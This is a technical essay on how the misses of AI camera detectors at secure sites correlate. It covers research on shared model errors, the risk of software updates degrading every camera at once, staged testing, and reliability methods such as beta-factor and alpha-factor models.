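| Task and training images | Correlation | One network wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same images | 0.71 | 9% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters, disjoint images | 0.58 | 10% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
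| CIFAR-10, same images | 0.73 | 28% | 22% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, disjoint images | 0.66 | 34% | 26% | 11% |

The loss of accuracy is puzzling. Gottschalk and colleagues say they trained every network on only half of the images to keep the comparison fair, so the networks trained on disjoint images should have been about as accurate as the others. If those networks were in fact trained on fewer images, part of the drop in correlation may come from their lower accuracy rather than from the different data. Either way, an assessor should look at the joint error rate as well as the correlation, since a less accurate second model can cancel the benefit of less correlated errors.

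The researchers also tested whether difficulty could explain why the networks' errors were correlated. They sorted the test pictures into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were, but the errors were still correlated within the groups. In the most uncertain group the correlation was about 0.25 when the networks shared no training images. In the most certain groups it was close to 1, so when one network made an error, the other almost always did too. Wrong labels might explain some of this, because two good networks would both seem to fail on a mislabelled letter.

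### Five angles, and training for independence

Networks given different views made much less correlated errors than networks trained on different images. In another experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits to five angles and trained one network for each angle. Of their tests, this is the closest to a site with a different model on each camera, although all five networks learned from the same digits. Each network was right on only 70 to 82 percent of the digits, but at least one of the five was right on 97 percent. The mean correlation between their errors was about 0.24.

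By comparison, when five networks all read the same picture of a letter, each was right about 91 percent of the time, and at least one of the five was right in 96 percent of cases. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but five less accurate networks with different views did about as well as five more accurate ones that shared a view.

If the five networks' errors were independent, the probability that all five are wrong would be the product of their error rates, about 0.0009. The observed value is 0.03, roughly 30 times as high. The beta model, with an average error rate of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.24, gives 0.024, which is much closer.

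The networks did not become independent by themselves, so Gottschalk and colleagues added a training penalty that grew when one network favoured the other's wrong answer. For two letter-recognition networks, a mild penalty lowered the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of their combined answer from 93.5 percent to almost 94.5 percent. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 percent to about 72 percent.

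With five letter-recognition networks, a strong penalty lowered the mean correlation from 0.70 to 0.43. However, one of the networks was then right only 39 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five was right fell from 96 to 93 percent. For the digits seen from five angles, the penalty did not help at any strength. A different penalty, aimed directly at the correlation, made the correlation negative but improved the combined results less than the first penalty did.

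A letter-reading network can avoid the first penalty by outputting a different wrong letter. This would not help a perimeter detector, because any wrong answer that raises no alarm is a miss.

### Same input or same error

Two models can err on the same input in different ways. If one network reads an A as an H and another reads it as an R, the user can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong. But two detectors that miss the same intruder fail together even if their errors differ, because neither raises an alarm. One might take the person for an animal while the other finds nothing in the picture.

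This affects which measures of overlap are useful. Vision researchers often use error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models with equal error rates, $\kappa$ is exactly the miss correlation $\rho$. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, criticise error consistency because it treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and they propose a measure that tells them apart. Their objection makes sense for language models, but an assessor who is counting misses wants exactly what error consistency measures.

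Theodoridis and colleagues developed a method to address both questions for detectors. It sorts the labelled objects into those found by both models, by only one or by neither, and then compares the types of error. They tested it on two detectors that both started from weights pretrained on MS-COCO. The less accurate one still found some objects that the other missed, so even closely related models can complement each other.

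Their method, like the standard benchmarks, also counts an object as missed if the detector finds it but draws the box too inaccurately. At a perimeter, a badly drawn box around a person would probably still raise the alarm. Overlap figures from benchmarks therefore include errors that a security assessor would not count as misses.

### Overlap between current vision models

Nagao and Machida tested seven detectors on the same pictures from their simulated car. Their figures for each pair give an estimate of the correlation between the errors of YOLOv8n and those of the other six:

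| Second detector | Correlation with YOLOv8n's errors |
|---|---|
| YOLOv11n | 0.72 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.71 |
| SSD | 0.64 |
| RetinaNet | 0.52 |
| RT-DETR | 0.41 |
| FCOS | 0.33 |

The estimates are approximate, and the errors include false detections. Still, as in the 2021 experiments, no pair comes close to independence. Architecture made almost no difference to the letter networks but seems to matter here. Adding one layer to a small network is a slight change, while these detectors come from different lines of research. They may also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

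Detectors from different families can also make the same errors. SSD isn't a YOLO model, but its errors overlapped with YOLOv8n's almost as much as those of the two relatives did. RetinaNet and FCOS use the same type of backbone, the part of a network that turns a picture into features. When at least one of them erred, both did 35 percent of the time. RetinaNet's errors overlapped more than that with those of SSD and each of the three YOLO models, none of which uses this type of backbone. Shared components are therefore only a rough guide to which detectors will fail together.

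Some shared errors come from the pictures themselves. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five image classifiers with the same pretraining and training images to diagnose skin conditions. All five misdiagnosed the same 823 pictures; if their errors had been independent, they would have shared no more than about three. The researchers then showed six experienced dermatologists 190 of these difficult pictures and 80 that every classifier had got right. The dermatologists were correct 30 percent of the time on the difficult pictures and 66 percent on the others. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, because tissue tests had confirmed most of the diagnoses that the researchers could trace. Blur in some of the pictures explains only part of the failure.

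If a picture doesn't contain enough information to detect something, another supplier's model will not detect it either, and a guard looking at the same screen may also miss it. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and vision models. The errors of a person and a model therefore overlap less than those of two related detectors, but they aren't independent.

Errors that many models share also seem more likely to persist when the image changes. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tracks whether models repeat their wrong answers after an image is disturbed. A wrong answer persisted 61 percent of the time when at least three quarters of the models from other families had also given it, and 27 percent of the time when at most a quarter had. In a second set of tests, the figures were 19 and 6 percent. The comparison doesn't control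 for how confident the models were. But if the pattern holds for detectors, a second camera would tend to help with the same easy cases as a second supplier, and neither would help with the hard ones.

Other evidence shows that the overlap between models is limited. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tests detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words. The detectors missed objects in particular parts of a scene, and those parts varied with the model and the description. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025) reports that 3D object detectors have correlated internal features when they share the same data and backbone, and more varied features when either changes.

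None of these correlations applies directly to a site's calculation. The letters and digits fill the picture and the network only has to name them, while a surveillance detector must first detect that someone is there. It also gets many frames in which to do so, so an error on a single still image is not equivalent to a missed intruder. The street scenes are simulated, and the skin pictures are close-ups that doctors took deliberately. Only a test on staged intrusions could show whether the errors of commercial security detectors overlap more or less than those of the research models. They might overlap less because some suppliers have large private collections of surveillance video, or more because the task is narrower and the pictures resemble one another.

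### Language models as an analogy

Language models have little in common with cameras, but they can be compared on a much larger scale because hundreds of models from many companies have answered the same exam questions, and their individual answers are public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Models from different companies therefore still showed most of this agreement.

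On a second set of questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the models are related. Buying one model from each company would have given a buyer almost no variety.

Those figures concern models making the same error, but other studies measured whether language models err on the same inputs, which is closer to the problem of misses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Grouping the items by how much human annotators disagreed explained only a small part of the dependence between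 errors, which suggests that, unlike in the dermatologists' results, the joint errors had little to do with what people find hard.

The benefit of changing suppliers varies. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two models that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while several other models correlated at about 0.9. That paper compared scores across 62 tasks, not individual errors, but it suggests that some pairs of leading models may differ far more than others.

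The most worrying finding is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this when they divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same after accounting for company and architecture. The cause is unknown, but question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, since mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Both studies measured agreement on wrong answers, which could increase even if the models didn't err together more often.

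Nagao and Machida's detectors show no such trend. FCOS, one of the two most accurate, overlapped least with YOLOv8n, while SSD, the least accurate, overlapped with it more than any other model outside the YOLO family. But seven small detectors are too few to rule the trend out.

If the trend did hold for detectors, better models would still be worth buying. Suppose two suppliers improve their detectors so that each misses 3 percent of intruders instead of 10, while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of intruders that both miss falls by half, from 3.7 to 1.8 percent. But an assessor who multiplied the two miss rates, as if the misses were independent, would expect only 0.09 percent, which is too low by a factor of about 20. For the older detectors, the same method gives 1 percent, which is too low by a factor of 3.7.

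## Software updates that change every camera at once

Suppliers usually deliver detector improvements as software updates, and a site with one kind of camera may install an update on all of them in a single night. While the shared model stays unchanged, its weaknesses also stay the same, so a tester who stages enough intrusions can measure how often the cameras miss one together. An update that worsens detection affects every camera from the same date, and no test before that date could have revealed the change.

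An update can also make a test result out of date, because a detection probability applies only to the conditions of the test, including the software version. Once the three cameras in the example run a new version, their detection probability of 0.9 is only a guess, though usually a good one, and many updates help. But no site could repeat a full set of trials after every update. The camera maker Axis released ten versions of one long-term support edition of its camera software between February and November 2026, although some were for only a few models (Axis, 2026).

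### Visible and silent failures

If an update stops the cameras or the server that analyses their pictures, the operators see blank screens within minutes. They know the site is less safe, and they can post guards and send out patrols until someone repairs the system.

In a silent failure, the cameras still send pictures and the model still raises alarms, but the model misses more intruders of some kind, perhaps those at long range or in poor light. Because nobody knows there is a problem, the site doesn't post extra guards. The assessment stays wrong until someone tests the cameras again.

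Software can make some silent failures visible. In November 2026 Axis added an "analytics stopped" message to its perimeter detection program for when the picture is fine but the analysis has ended. Such a message can't help when the model is still running but performs worse.

### The arithmetic of a bad update

Suppose that with probability 0.01 an update has put all three cameras into a bad state, which raises each camera's miss probability from 0.1 to 0.8. Within either state, the misses are independent. The average miss probability of one camera is then

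$$0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.107.$$

An assessor who multiplies this average by itself gets 0.107³, or about 0.0012, hardly more than the original 0.001. The true chance that all three miss is

$$0.99 \times 0.1^3 + 0.01 \times 0.8^3 = 0.00099 + 0.00512 \approx 0.0061,$$

which is five times as high. More than four fifths of it comes from the bad state, in which the cameras together miss about half of all intruders.

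The average miss probability of 0.107 is misleading because each camera's actual probability is almost always 0.1 and occasionally 0.8, and all three cameras change together. Multiplying the averages treats each camera as if it switched to 0.8 independently, in which case all three would be at 0.8 together only one time in a million.

The correlation between two cameras' misses is only about 0.05 here. Even with that correlation included, the beta model puts the chance that all three miss at 0.0032, about half the true figure. The estimate is low because the beta model spreads difficulty smoothly, and a rare state in which every camera is likely to miss produces more triple misses at the same correlation.

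With the arrival times used earlier for EASI, the probability of interruption is 0.929 in the normal state and 0.344 in the bad one. The IAEA tells assessors to judge a site by its weakest path, not its average path. The same reasoning applies to the site's weakest state, so 0.344 is a better measure of the site than the average over both states, 0.923, even though a designer would probably accept that average.

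How long a bad update goes unnoticed matters as much as how often one arrives. If one bad update arrives every ten years and goes unnoticed for about five weeks, the cameras are in the bad state 1 percent of the time. If the operators found each one within a day, the chance that all three cameras miss would fall from 0.0061 to about 0.0011.

A fault this large is easy to find right after an update. Suppose that after each update a tester walks past one camera ten times, and the site rejects the update if the camera misses four or more walks. A camera in the bad state would pass this check less than once in a thousand times, and a normal one would fail it about once in 80. But a tester who pooled results from many years would need thousands of trials to tell a miss rate of 0.107 from one of 0.100.

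### How a faulty file passed every check

The best-documented case of an update disabling many machines at once involves CrowdStrike, which sells software that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, a new configuration file from the company crashed Windows computers around the world. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that the failure affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Linux and macOS computers did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*.

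CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input values. The file held patterns for the software on each computer to compare with the computer's activity. The definition of these patterns listed 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files caused no harm because they had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last position, so the software never read the missing value. The file of 19 July required a specific value there, so the software tried to read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

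Several checks could have caught this. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard, and a stress test used a pattern designed to match anything. A validation program examined the new file, but it also assumed 21 inputs. Several earlier files had worked without trouble in the field. The tests and the earlier files all avoided the missing value, so their successes provided no evidence about what would happen when the software needed it. Someone who gave each check a modest chance of missing a fault and multiplied the chances would therefore have been wrong to conclude that a fault was very unlikely to get through.

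By 29 July, about 99 percent of the affected product's Windows installations were online again. CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. It also began testing every new set of patterns; previously it had stress-tested only the first of each type. It now sends new files to a small group of machines first, then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step and restoring the previous file if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where they receive the files.

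CrowdStrike stresses that the file was separate from its machine-learning models, so the outage is evidence about release practices, not learned detectors. A camera supplier that copied CrowdStrike's new staged release procedure could still overlook a detector that had started to miss people. CrowdStrike expects staged release to reveal crashes, sudden increases in false alarms and poor performance, and missed detections cause none of these.

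### Cameras that failed together

Most recent camera outages caused by shared services have been visible. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud computing business disrupted many online services, and users reported that their Amazon Ring doorbell cameras had stopped working (OPB, *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*, 2025).

Verkada, which sells cameras that customers manage through its cloud service, had several smaller incidents in 2026. In February, one camera model on a shared mobile connection was offline for 21 hours because the network provider had an outage, according to Pingoru, a service that tracks such incidents. On 7 May, some cameras appeared offline for 34 minutes, and the fault also affected camera analytics, alarms and access control (Pingoru, *Verkada incident*, 2026). A nuclear site that keeps its cameras off the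 public internet would have avoided all of these failures. But if one server on the site analyses the video from every camera, a fault there could have the same effect.

Silent failures leave less evidence, and most public evidence of them comes from lists of corrected faults and from users' complaints. Fortinet's *Resolved issues* lists a fault that stopped motion detection on other makers' cameras after an upgrade to firmware, the software built into a device. On a TP-Link forum, Alektrum (2026), in *Event Detection does no longer work after FW Upgrade*, described three cameras that stopped detecting events after an upgrade, and a second user had the same problem with four. Both fixed it by removing the cameras from their video recorder's list and adding them again, so the fault was probably in the connection to the recorder rather than the detection model.

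In those cases detection stopped altogether, which an owner notices sooner or later. Assessors should worry more about a partial loss, like the one a user reported in December 2025 in the forum thread *Problems after firmware upgrade*. The user said that cameras with new firmware still detected people and vehicles, but not as well as before, though nobody confirmed this. A company representative asked for a diagram comparing the detection distance before and after the upgrade, which only an owner who had measured the distance beforehand could draw accurately.

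An update can weaken detection without changing the detection model. Axis has corrected faults including dark, noisy pictures after an upgrade on one camera model and loss of focus after an upgrade or restart on several others. On another camera model, the detection program could fail to find objects because the camera allocated power incorrectly. A site with many cameras of one of these models could have had the fault on all of them.

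### Better on average, worse on some cases

Even a successful update to a detection model can introduce new misses. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured how common these are in image classifiers. They compared two networks with the same design and training pictures but different random starting values. Each was right on 78.3 percent of test pictures, but they gave different answers on 10.4 percent. If half of those changes were improvements and half were new errors, replacing one network with the other would produce new errors on 5.2 percent of pictures without changing accuracy.

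In another test, Yan and colleagues retrained a smaller network. Its error rate went from 30.24 to 30.29 percent, but 6.44 percent of the pictures were negative flips, meaning the old version got them right and the new version got them wrong. A large improvement in accuracy does not prevent negative flips either. When the researchers replaced AlexNet, an early image network, with a much more accurate one, about 3 percent of the pictures still changed from right to wrong.

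Negative flips are closely related to miss correlation. If the old and new models both have error rate $p$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{negative flip rate} = p(1-p)(1-\rho).$$

The figures for the retrained network give a correlation of about 0.70, similar to what Gottschalk and colleagues found between two letter-reading networks trained on the same images. For object detectors, Nagao and Machida's results imply a correlation of about 0.72 between the errors of YOLOv8n and its successor YOLOv11n. If both have YOLOv8n's error rate of 19 percent, the formula gives a rough estimate that the upgrade would introduce new errors on about 4 percent of objects. Some of these would be false detections, so the share of newly missed objects would be smaller.

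Developers usually update a model to train it on more data, but more data does not remove the problem. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes the ordinary method, in which developers fine-tune the original network on the old and new examples together. The new model is more accurate, but it has a high rate of negative flips, which are errors on inputs the old model got right.

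For a site with several cameras, it matters where the new misses fall. Suppose an update helps the three cameras in easy and middling conditions and harms them in hard ones:

| Conditions | Share of intrusions | One camera misses, before | One camera misses, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Middling | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average, one camera | | 0.100 | 0.093 |
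| All three miss | | 0.022 | 0.051 |

Each camera now misses fewer intruders, and a supplier could truthfully advertise the improvement. But the chance that all three miss the same intruder has more than doubled, because the remaining misses occur mostly in conditions the cameras share.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues propose focal distillation, which penalises the new model when its output differs from the old model's, especially on pictures that the old model got right. In the test with the retrained network, this cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the error rate rose only slightly, to 30.47 percent. The old test results are therefore a better guide to the new model. However, the method also preserved more of the old errors. Both models were wrong on 28 percent of the pictures, compared with 24 percent without focal distillation.

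### Releasing an update in stages

A site can limit the damage by updating one camera at a time. With a bad update of the kind described above, the chance that all three cameras miss depends on how many have it:

| Cameras with the bad update | All three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| One | 0.008 |
| Two | 0.064 |
| Three | 0.512 |

The order in which cameras are updated also matters. In the EASI example, a bad update would lower the probability of interruption from 0.929 to 0.780 if installed only on the first camera, but only to 0.927 if installed only on the third. The last camera on the path is therefore a good place to try an update, provided its view is similar enough to the others' for the result to apply to them.

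Testing an update on a few cameras before installing it on the rest requires someone to stage intrusions. An online service that updates a hundredth of its machines gets thousands of results within an hour, but a camera at a nuclear site may go for years without a real intruder in view, so waiting alone may not reveal whether the update works.

### Replaying recorded intrusions

The cheapest way to test an update is to use a fixed set of recordings. The site stages intrusions in different weather, light and clothing, at different distances and speeds, and saves the video from every camera. Before installing an update, the assessor runs the old and new versions on the same recordings and compares their results on each one.

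Comparing only the total number of missed intrusions before and after an update can hide new failures. The old version might miss 20 of 200 recorded intrusions and the new one 18, because the new version catches 12 that the old one missed but misses ten that the old one caught. If all ten show people in fog, the site has a new problem that the total conceals. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same case for learned world models, which predict how a scene will develop. In one benchmark, correcting a fault moved the model's accuracy only from 48.3 to 48.5 percent, so a check based on accuracy would have passed both versions. The paper proposes running a fixed set of tests on each version and comparing the outcomes test by test.

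If the recordings show each intrusion from every camera on the path, the assessor can also count the intrusions that all the cameras miss. An update that increases this count has made the site easier to enter, even if each camera's total number of misses is unchanged.

If the new version misses none of 300 intrusions that the old one caught, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that it would newly miss no more than about 1 percent of similar intrusions. This gives little evidence about kinds of intrusion missing from the set. CrowdStrike's 12 test cases, for example, left out the one input that mattered. The site should therefore add new recordings over time and keep them from the supplier, because a model trained on the test recordings would do well on them even if it had not improved in general.

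Replaying recordings also bypasses the lens and the settings that produce the picture, so it would not have revealed the dark pictures or the lost focus that Axis corrected. The tester still needs to walk past each updated camera a few times. When the detector runs inside the camera, the supplier also has to provide a way to feed it recorded video.

### Going back, and the price of waiting

If a test goes badly, the site needs to return to the previous version, which is not always possible. Alektrum found no way to do so on the TP-Link cameras. The site also needs to restore the old settings. Axis recently fixed a fault that kept its perimeter program from restoring some of its analytics settings from a backup. An operator who restores a previous version should therefore repeat at least the short walking test.

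Staged release also leaves the site running mixed versions for a while. This may reduce joint misses, as permanently running different models might, but nobody has assessed that mixture, and operators must handle cameras that behave differently. A site sometimes cannot avoid mixing versions. Axis has changed the hardware in some existing camera models, and the new units run only recent software, so a replacement for a broken camera may be unable to run the version that the site tested.

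The more serious problem is delay in fixing security flaws. Axis supplies its object detector only as part of the camera's operating system, so a site may have to accept a new detector to get a security fix. Axis also supports only the latest version in each edition. An operator who spends a month testing the detector leaves known flaws open for that month. Attackers do target cameras. SecurityInfoWatch's *Hunt.io Research Highlights Remote Access Risks for IP Camera Deployments* (2026) describes the compromise of more than 14,000 cameras, although Hunt.io attributed this to insecure remote access, not late updates.

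Long-term support editions reduce the conflict. Axis keeps the features of such an edition fixed for five years while still correcting faults and security flaws, so the detector should change less often (Axis, 2025). But these updates can still cause problems. An April 2025 update removed a sound-analysis program from several products, and Axis restored it in July. A June 2026 update changed how some cameras run models that use low-precision numbers. Li's comparisons of the same model on different platforms suggest that such a change can alter a detector's output even if its weights stay the same.

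A site could ask its supplier to deliver security fixes separately from detector changes, then install the fixes quickly after a short test. If the supplier can't do that and the security flaw is urgent, the operators can install the whole update immediately, treat the cameras as untested, and post extra guards on the path until the replay and walking tests are complete.

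## Estimating dependence and putting it into an assessment

An assessor who accepts that the cameras' misses are correlated still has to estimate the correlation. No published assessment of a physical protection system seems to do this for its sensors, though assessments of real sites are seldom public. Researchers have improved other parts of the calculation. *Stochastic multi path vulnerability assessment*, a study of nuclear facilities, runs 100,000 simulations to represent uncertainty about detection and other inputs, but its abstract does not mention dependence between sensors. In a related field, *New perspectives on the optimal placement of detectors for suicide bombers* (2024) states that detectors "work independently of one another".

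Reactor safety analysts have modelled shared failures since the 1970s, and security assessors can use their methods. The crudest of these methods requires no data on joint misses.

### Crediting a group with its best member

The assessor can treat all the cameras that run one model as a group and assign the group a detection probability no higher than that of its best camera. In the three-camera example, the chance that all three miss is then 0.1 instead of 0.001. This is the upper bound under any dependence, so the true chance can't be higher unless the single-camera figures are wrong.

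EASI also requires the probability that the first two cameras both miss. The rule sets the probability that all cameras in a run miss to the lowest miss probability among them. With three equal cameras, this joint probability is 0.1 after each camera, so the second and third contribute nothing. The probability of interruption is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, compared with 0.929 under independence. If the second camera missed only 5 percent of intruders, it would add 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 to the probability of interruption.

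Deciding which sensors belong in the group takes some judgement. In its handbook for analysing events at power plants, the NRC groups redundant components if analysts use the same failure data for them. It notes that components from different manufacturers don't necessarily differ in design, which is equally true of cameras. The NRC generally keeps components in separate groups if they differ enough to need separate data, but acknowledges that this can understate the risk, because they may still share an environment or a maintenance crew. Multiplying the camera group's bound of 0.1 by a fence sensor's miss probability can understate the risk for the same reason. The bound covers dependence among the cameras, but the multiplication assumes that the fence sensor is independent of them.

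Analysts of earthquake risk at nuclear plants have long relied on similar extremes. They either use the weakest component to represent a group or assume that failures are fully independent or fully dependent, according to *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* (Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu, 2026).

This rule gives one camera and ten identical cameras the same score, so a site's operator can't use it to decide whether a fourth camera is worth buying. It is still a sensible default when there are no data on joint misses, and a design that meets its requirement under the rule needs no further work on dependence within the group.

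### The beta-factor model

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides a component's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that defeat every component in the group at once, and the remaining failures are independent. If each of $n$ cameras misses with probability $p$, then

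$$P(\text{all } n \text{ miss}) \approx \beta p + \bigl[(1-\beta)p\bigr]^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and β = 0.3, the shared part is 0.03 and the independent part is 0.07³, or about 0.0003, for a total of 0.030. Adding cameras shrinks only the independent part, so 3 percent of intruders would still go undetected even with a hundred cameras.

The beta-distributed miss probability gave 0.019 for three cameras at ρ = 0.3. The two parameters are not quite the same thing, but they are close here, since β = 0.3 implies a correlation of about 0.28 between two cameras. The table compares the methods, using the earlier arrival times for the probability of interruption with three cameras:

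| Method | All three miss | With ten cameras, all ten miss | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.929 |
| Beta distribution, ρ = 0.3 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.909 |
| Beta factor, β = 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.908 |
| Best member only | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.855 |

The probability that two cameras both miss an intruder is nearly the same in the two models, at 3.5 percent under the beta factor and 3.7 percent under the beta distribution. A third camera helps much less under the beta factor. It catches only 13 percent of the intruders that both other cameras missed, because the shared cause hides most of them from every camera. Under the beta distribution, those intruders are only harder than average to detect, and the third camera catches nearly half of them.

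Whether the beta factor or the beta distribution is more realistic depends on whether the model misses some people from every view. In Nagao and Machida's driving simulation, the share of errors that no camera corrected kept falling with each added camera, which looks more like the beta distribution than the hard floor assumed by the beta factor. But a bad software update could suddenly create such a floor. The beta factor is the more cautious choice, and in this EASI example it barely changes the result.

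A floor matters more as the cameras get better. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, points out that when independent failures are rare, even a small common cause can account for most of the probability that two barriers fail together. If two sensors each fail independently once in a thousand intrusions, and a shared cause defeats both once in ten thousand, the shared cause produces about 99 percent of their joint failures.

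### Where β comes from

Analysts choose β by judgement, from a checklist, or from failure data. Humphreys published a widely used checklist in 1987. The analyst grades a system from "a" to "e" on eight factors, such as separation, similarity and training, then adds the scores for those grades and divides by a constant. The worst system gets a β of 0.30 and the best gets 0.001. The industrial standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions, which gives a β between 0.01 and 0.10 for sensors.

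Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that even designers find many of the IEC checklist's questions ambiguous, that nobody explains the scores, and that improving on one or two questions leaves β unchanged. A more basic problem for cameras that share a learned detector is that the checklist's β ranges come from hardware. At the IEC maximum β of 10 percent, 1.1 percent of intruders would get past all three cameras. Measured error correlations between vision models mostly lie between about 0.3 and 0.75, so a β of 10 percent is probably too low for identical copies of one model, even allowing for the cameras' different views.

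The model also works badly for sensors with unequal miss rates. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that uses the geometric mean of the components' failure rates, but warn that the result may be unrealistic if the rates differ greatly. For example, if two sensors miss 10 percent and 0.1 percent of intruders, the geometric mean is 1 percent, and with β = 0.3 the shared part alone is 0.3 percent. This is impossible because it is three times the better sensor's miss rate. An assessor should therefore check any figure from the model against the best-member bound.

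### Counting how many fail at once

The beta-factor model has no place for an intruder whom two of three cameras miss for a shared reason. The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses for its own plant models, does. For a group of $m$ components, it defines

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of recorded failure events in which exactly $k$ components failed. If three components each fail with total probability $Q_t$ and one working component is enough, the handbook gives the probability that the group fails as

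$$Q_S = (\alpha_1 Q_t)^3 + \tfrac{3}{2}(\alpha_1 Q_t)(\alpha_2 Q_t) + \alpha_3 Q_t.$$

The first term covers three separate failures, the second covers a shared failure of two components plus a separate failure of the third, and the last covers a shared failure of all three.

Suppose testers stage 1,000 intrusions past the three cameras. Exactly one camera misses in 135 of them, exactly two miss in 54, and all three miss in 19. This makes 300 individual misses, or 100 per camera, so $Q_t$ is 0.1. The alpha factors are 135, 54 and 19, each divided by their total of 208, and the formula gives 0.012 for the probability that all three miss. But all three missed 19 of the 1,000 intrusions, a rate of 0.019.

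The discrepancy arises because the formula assumes staggered testing, in which engineers test the components at different times. In the trials, every camera faces every intrusion, so one triple miss adds three to the count of individual misses. Triple misses therefore account for 57 of the 300 individual misses, or 19 percent. The corrected last term is 19 percent of 0.1, or 0.019, which matches the trials on its own. The first two terms overcount by another 0.0025, because the 19 triple misses already include any that coincided by chance. For pumps that fail once in a thousand demands, the overcount would be negligible.

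An assessor who has such counts doesn't need the model. The model is meant to let a plant with few recorded joint failures take the ratios from other plants and apply them to its own failure rate. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, list the assumptions behind this: the ratios hold at the new site, all the components in a group are alike, and every cause of failure can spread through the whole group.

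They relax the last two assumptions by giving each shared feature its own factor. In their invented example, two pumps share a maintenance team and a location, and one of them shares only an installation procedure with a third pump. When one pump fails, the calculated probability that the failure also involves the other is 3.9 percent for the pair with the same team and location, and 0.1 percent for the pair with only the same procedure. An assessor could use the same approach for a site where two cameras run the same model and a third runs a different model but is exposed to the same fog.

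Estimating the borrowed ratios requires many recorded failures. The NRC has a large collection for pumps and valves, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that recorded common-cause events at US nuclear plants fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. This decline makes the factors harder to estimate. When a motor-driven pump fails to start, a second pump is estimated to fail with it about 1 percent of the time in general, and 3.5 percent of the time when the cause is environmental. Cameras that share a model and are exposed to the same weather probably fail together far more often than pumps do, but there is no public collection of camera misses from which to estimate their factors.

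### Software with few recorded failures

Nuclear engineers face the same shortage with digital control systems. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, searched 1,580 reports of safety-significant events from 2016 to 2023 and found 43 that involved digital systems, 20 of them related to software. A broader industry database contained 178 software-related failures over 27 years, but 109 had no known cause. The records also rarely include how often a device had to act or how long it had been running, so nobody can turn the counts into failure rates. The full study, the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), recommends collecting better data.

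Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, try to estimate β without such data. They adapt Humphreys' checklist to software and allow β to range from 0.001 to 0.999. The two factors they weight most are how much the copies of the software differ and how similar their inputs are. Input similarity replaces physical separation, because moving a computer to another room protects its software only if the move changes what the software receives. Cameras with different views would score better on input similarity than cameras side by side.

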